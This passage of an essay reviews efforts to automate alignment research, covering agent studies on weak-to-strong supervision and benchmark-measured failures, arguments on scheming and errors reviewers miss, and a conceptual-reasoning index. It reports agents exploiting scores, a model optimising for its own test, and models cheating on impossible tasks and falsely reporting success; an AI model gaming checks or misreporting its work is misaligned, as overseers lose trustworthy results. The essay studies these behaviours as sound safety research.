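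*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more basic criterion, whether the proposed method is sound. The researchers reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models in that study rated unsound ideas as sound. A rubric alone cannot correct this, because the grader has to recognise a flaw before it can take off marks.

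### What success or failure would mean for the explanations

Models have learned to predict which papers researchers cite and which journals publish them. We would expect this under both the data-scarcity and the feedback explanations, because these tasks have thousands of examples and clear answers. Nobody has yet shown that training on such records makes models better at the different task of choosing a worthwhile question.

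If people carried out a citation-trained model's proposals and found them clearly better than those of a model without that training, slow feedback would be a smaller obstacle than the feedback explanation implies, because the reception of old papers could substitute for the results of new projects. The data-scarcity explanation would also need revision. Tong and colleagues used only titles, abstracts, dates and citation counts, so success would mean that a model can learn to choose projects without records of researchers' reasoning.

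Failure would be harder to interpret, because citations might be too poor a grade, as the feedback explanation suggests, or abstracts might omit what good choices depend on, as the data-scarcity explanation suggests. To find out which, researchers could train one copy of a model on the same abstracts, graded by experimental results instead of citations, and another on full project histories, still graded by citations. If the experimental results helped and the histories did not, weak feedback would be the main obstacle.

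## Alignment research: where some questions have a score and others have none

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, including future systems more capable than people. Some of its questions have a score, such as how often a model lies on a standard test, but others have none, such as whether the next generation of models will be dangerous in a way that no test covers. The field therefore needs research judgment both where feedback is quick and where it is not.

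### Why the order of skills matters

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, usually has a score, and AI is already speeding it up. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because of AI itself (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). If alignment research depends more on judgments that machines cannot yet make, it will speed up less.

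Suppose two projects would each take people 100 hours. The capabilities project needs 5 hours of human judgment and the alignment project needs 40, and AI does everything else 20 times as fast. The capabilities project then takes about 10 hours and the alignment project 43. Even if the AI's share took no time, the alignment project would take 40 hours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins a 2025 essay with this concern. He argues that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, may take an enormous amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it. He therefore proposes first building AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This intermediate goal cannot be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would meet it. But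 it may not be much easier if most of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting trustworthy research from machines, a possibility Carlsmith considers but doubts.

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest kind, which he calls "number go up", researchers can measure whether the work succeeded. Some alignment research is like this, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users. A second kind resembles ordinary science. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. He puts much of alignment research here and calls it empirical. The third kind, conceptual alignment research, includes identifying threats that nobody can yet test for and planning an overall strategy. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and he thinks they have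 a poor record at this, since disagreements in philosophy and futurism last far longer than in physics.

Carlsmith recommends automating empirical alignment research first and then using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on whether debate between AI models helps people spot bad arguments, or on how models that behave well on checkable tasks behave on tasks that can't be checked. He also argues that companies have a financial reason to solve the evaluation problem, because capabilities research and other sciences need good evaluation too. But they might solve it only after AI had greatly accelerated capabilities research, which would leave little time for alignment.

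His essay supports both the data-scarcity and feedback explanations. Alignment is a young field, so machines have few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to correct them.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's first study of automated alignment research, in April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher often got this wrong, and a student that merely imitated it would repeat its mistakes. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

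share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the best accuracy is 80% and the student's actual accuracy is 75%, the student gains 15 of a possible 20 points over the teacher, so the share is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

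The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would have totalled 112. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions to the test that produced the final score. Some of the gains came from exploiting the score instead of supervising the student better, and Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this.

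Results on unseen tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and found no significant improvement. They tested only one method with a simple setup, so this is weak evidence about whether such methods work on large models.

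People contributed a little to the direction of the research by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example carried. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when researchers can use a score to find the few good ideas, but without a score, more ideas would only add to what reviewers have to read.

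Anthropic chose this problem partly because a general solution would help with tasks that have no score. If a strong model could learn well from a weak teacher's mistaken labels, it might also learn to plan research projects from people's imperfect judgments. Poor feedback would then matter much less than the feedback explanation implies.

### Fixing failures that have benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, invasion of privacy and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with the user). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other agents had written. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a training method and tried it on a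 small open model for about 30 minutes.

A program measured what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, so a method had to help on every benchmark to do well.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck would typically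 make the best one look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was.

On deception, the agents' lead over a typical human proposal was much larger than their lead over the best one. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six researchers. It also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best researcher closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

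On all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the researchers had hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the problem in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to tests they had not seen.

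The methods also reduced the models' general abilities more than the headline results suggest. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced these abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a moderate loss. The appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the models became worse at following instructions on all ten problems. On five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

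Another experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri test of all ten problems, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that test, so the comparison probably makes its work look better than it is. Commercial alignment training also has to address many problems the test doesn't cover.

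Both studies support the feedback explanation, because the agents did well where a program could grade each attempt within hours. The second also suggests that written records matter. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. That comparison used only one run with the survey and one without. If the result replicates, agents may do worse on problems that nobody has written about.

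### Errors that reviewers would miss

Forecasting the risks of future systems has no score and little past data to learn from. A company about to release a new model needs to know whether the model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims, but the company cannot safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could make such a model look safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about future models, and combining many research findings into a single estimate of risk.

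Developers can draw the wrong conclusion from findings that are each correct. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, then read ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that it isn't scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the chance of scheming is about 33%. Papers by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer with the same biases is likely to share them too.

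Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to spot than errors in people's research. A model that learns from human approval will stop making the mistakes that reviewers notice but may keep making the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. If training eliminates 80 of those 90, reviewers will still miss 10 errors, but those will be half of the total instead of a tenth. Training for approval therefore need not make the research worse, but it makes the research look better than it is. The number of missed errors also grows if AI produces far more research than people did.

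Their evidence about current models is only indirect. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. These results show that models produce misleading work when they cannot do a task. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures do not measure how many errors escape review.

Human scientists have also made large errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on later correction, because a company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is most convincing for a system that could cause a catastrophe. With weaker systems, people can still discover mistakes after release with tolerable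 harm, although the lessons may not apply to stronger systems.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can check an answer to whether an AI system is conscious, but experts can often agree that a particular argument about it is bad. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic to build a measure on this idea. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

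| Test | Weight | What a model has to do | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate arguments against written positions as experts did | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer questions on decisions that involve predictions or copies of itself | 100 |

The largest test contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Epoch AI describes the test's score as the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The test's ceiling is 85 because the experts do not fully agree with one another. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

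One example in the team's paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from two facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this objection close to 0 out of 1, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critic objects that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection close to 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, accepted the first objection and gave it 0.9 for strength.

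Scores on the index rose roughly in a straight line from late 2024 to August 2026, when Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6. This progress is some evidence against a strict feedback explanation, because the questions have no answers that a program could check. Models may have learned to judge arguments from the many that people have written, or the skill may carry over from tasks with verifiable rewards.

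But the index has important limits as a measure of judgment. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. In an earlier version of the collection, models wrote a disproportionate share of the bad arguments, and the long human-written ones were almost always good, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. A model's beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. And finding the flaw in an argument is easier than choosing what to study. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between research proposals, the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time.

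### Three alignment tasks compared

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. The table applies them to a problem from Anthropic's August study and to two tasks that Africa discusses.

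| Property | Reduce sycophancy in a small model | Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Judge from all the evidence how far to trust a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Cheap: benchmarks exist | Hard: a test may measure the wrong thing | Hard: the model may behave differently after release |
| Specification | Clear | Poor: specifying the problem is the task | Poor: experts disagree on what evidence is enough |
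| Feedback | Within hours | Slow: flaws may emerge in later research | Very slow, and possibly too late |
| Training data | Many papers and datasets | Few good examples | Very few complete examples |
| Breadth | Mostly machine learning | Machine learning and philosophy | Technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge |

Deceptive alignment means a model behaves well in training while hiding different aims. Africa thinks AI can suggest many possible definitions of it but cannot yet tell which one captures the real concern. In March 2026 he expected AI to make this kind of work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months. He predicted that AI would almost completely automate well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to take over judgments about overall trust and strategy last.

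Anthropic's August study fits the last of these forecasts and goes somewhat beyond it, because the agents chose their own training methods. Africa was probably too cautious about mathematics, which he tentatively expected to lag experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. When he wrote, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 37.5%. By September a model had solved nearly all of a revised version, and in November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

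The five properties are useful for planning, but they cannot show which explanation of the lag is right. The first task is easy on all five and the other two are hard on all five, so either scarce data or weak feedback could account for the difference. Judging philosophical arguments is a better test because people have published many such arguments but settled few of them, so data is plentiful while feedback is weak. The steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that plentiful data can partly make up for weak feedback.

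### Making more questions measurable

One response is to build scores for alignment questions that now have none. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new problems will appear in the next generation of AI systems, using earlier generations as examples. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main limit on alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good measurements. Once a benchmark exists, agents can try hundreds of methods in two days at about $4 an hour each, the cost of running the model in the August study.

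But a score is only as good as the judgment of the people who chose it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the results of honesty tests helps little if the tests do not measure honesty. Researchers also cannot check whether skill at a measurable task carries over to an unmeasurable one, since that would require measuring the second task. Carlsmith's plan to begin with empirical research faces the same difficulty when it reaches questions that no experiment can settle. A bad measure may even be worse than none, because agents will find ways to raise the score, and the rising score will falsely reassure people.

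Hidden tests, like the ones in Anthropic's studies, reduce this danger but cannot reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. Predicting new problems from old ones is also hard because there are few cases to learn from. A company that released four models a year would have only 20 examples after five years, whereas forecasting models train on thousands of resolved questions.

Researchers could still test how well machines design measurements. They could give agents and human experts only what was known before a model's release, and ask each group to write tests for problems that might appear. They would then run the tests on the released model and, once users had discovered problems, count how many of those each group's tests had caught. This would score a skill that now has no score, at least for problems that eventually come to light.

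### Keeping people for the choice of direction

Africa prefers to leave the technical work to AI and have people define problems and choose directions. He argues that as experiments become cheaper, a good choice of direction becomes more valuable. In his view, funders should therefore support experienced researchers with good judgment and stop paying mainly for people to carry out experiments.

Anthropic's August study seems to count against this, but only for small choices. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, but people had already chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks for both. The result suggests that agents no longer need help choosing a method once they have a score, but it doesn't show whether they could have chosen the problems.

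The more serious difficulty is that human judgment is scarce and unreliable. Scarcity matters most for checking results. The agents in the August study wrote up 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to read at an hour each. Choosing ten problems takes far less time, so people could keep doing that without slowing the research much, but they may choose badly. The researchers who judged proposals for Baig and colleagues hardly agreed with one another at first, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval is a poor guide to correctness on these questions.

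Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated research continues without waiting for approval and people step in only when they find a problem. This would avoid some of the delay and save a great deal of human time, but it would not protect against errors that people miss.
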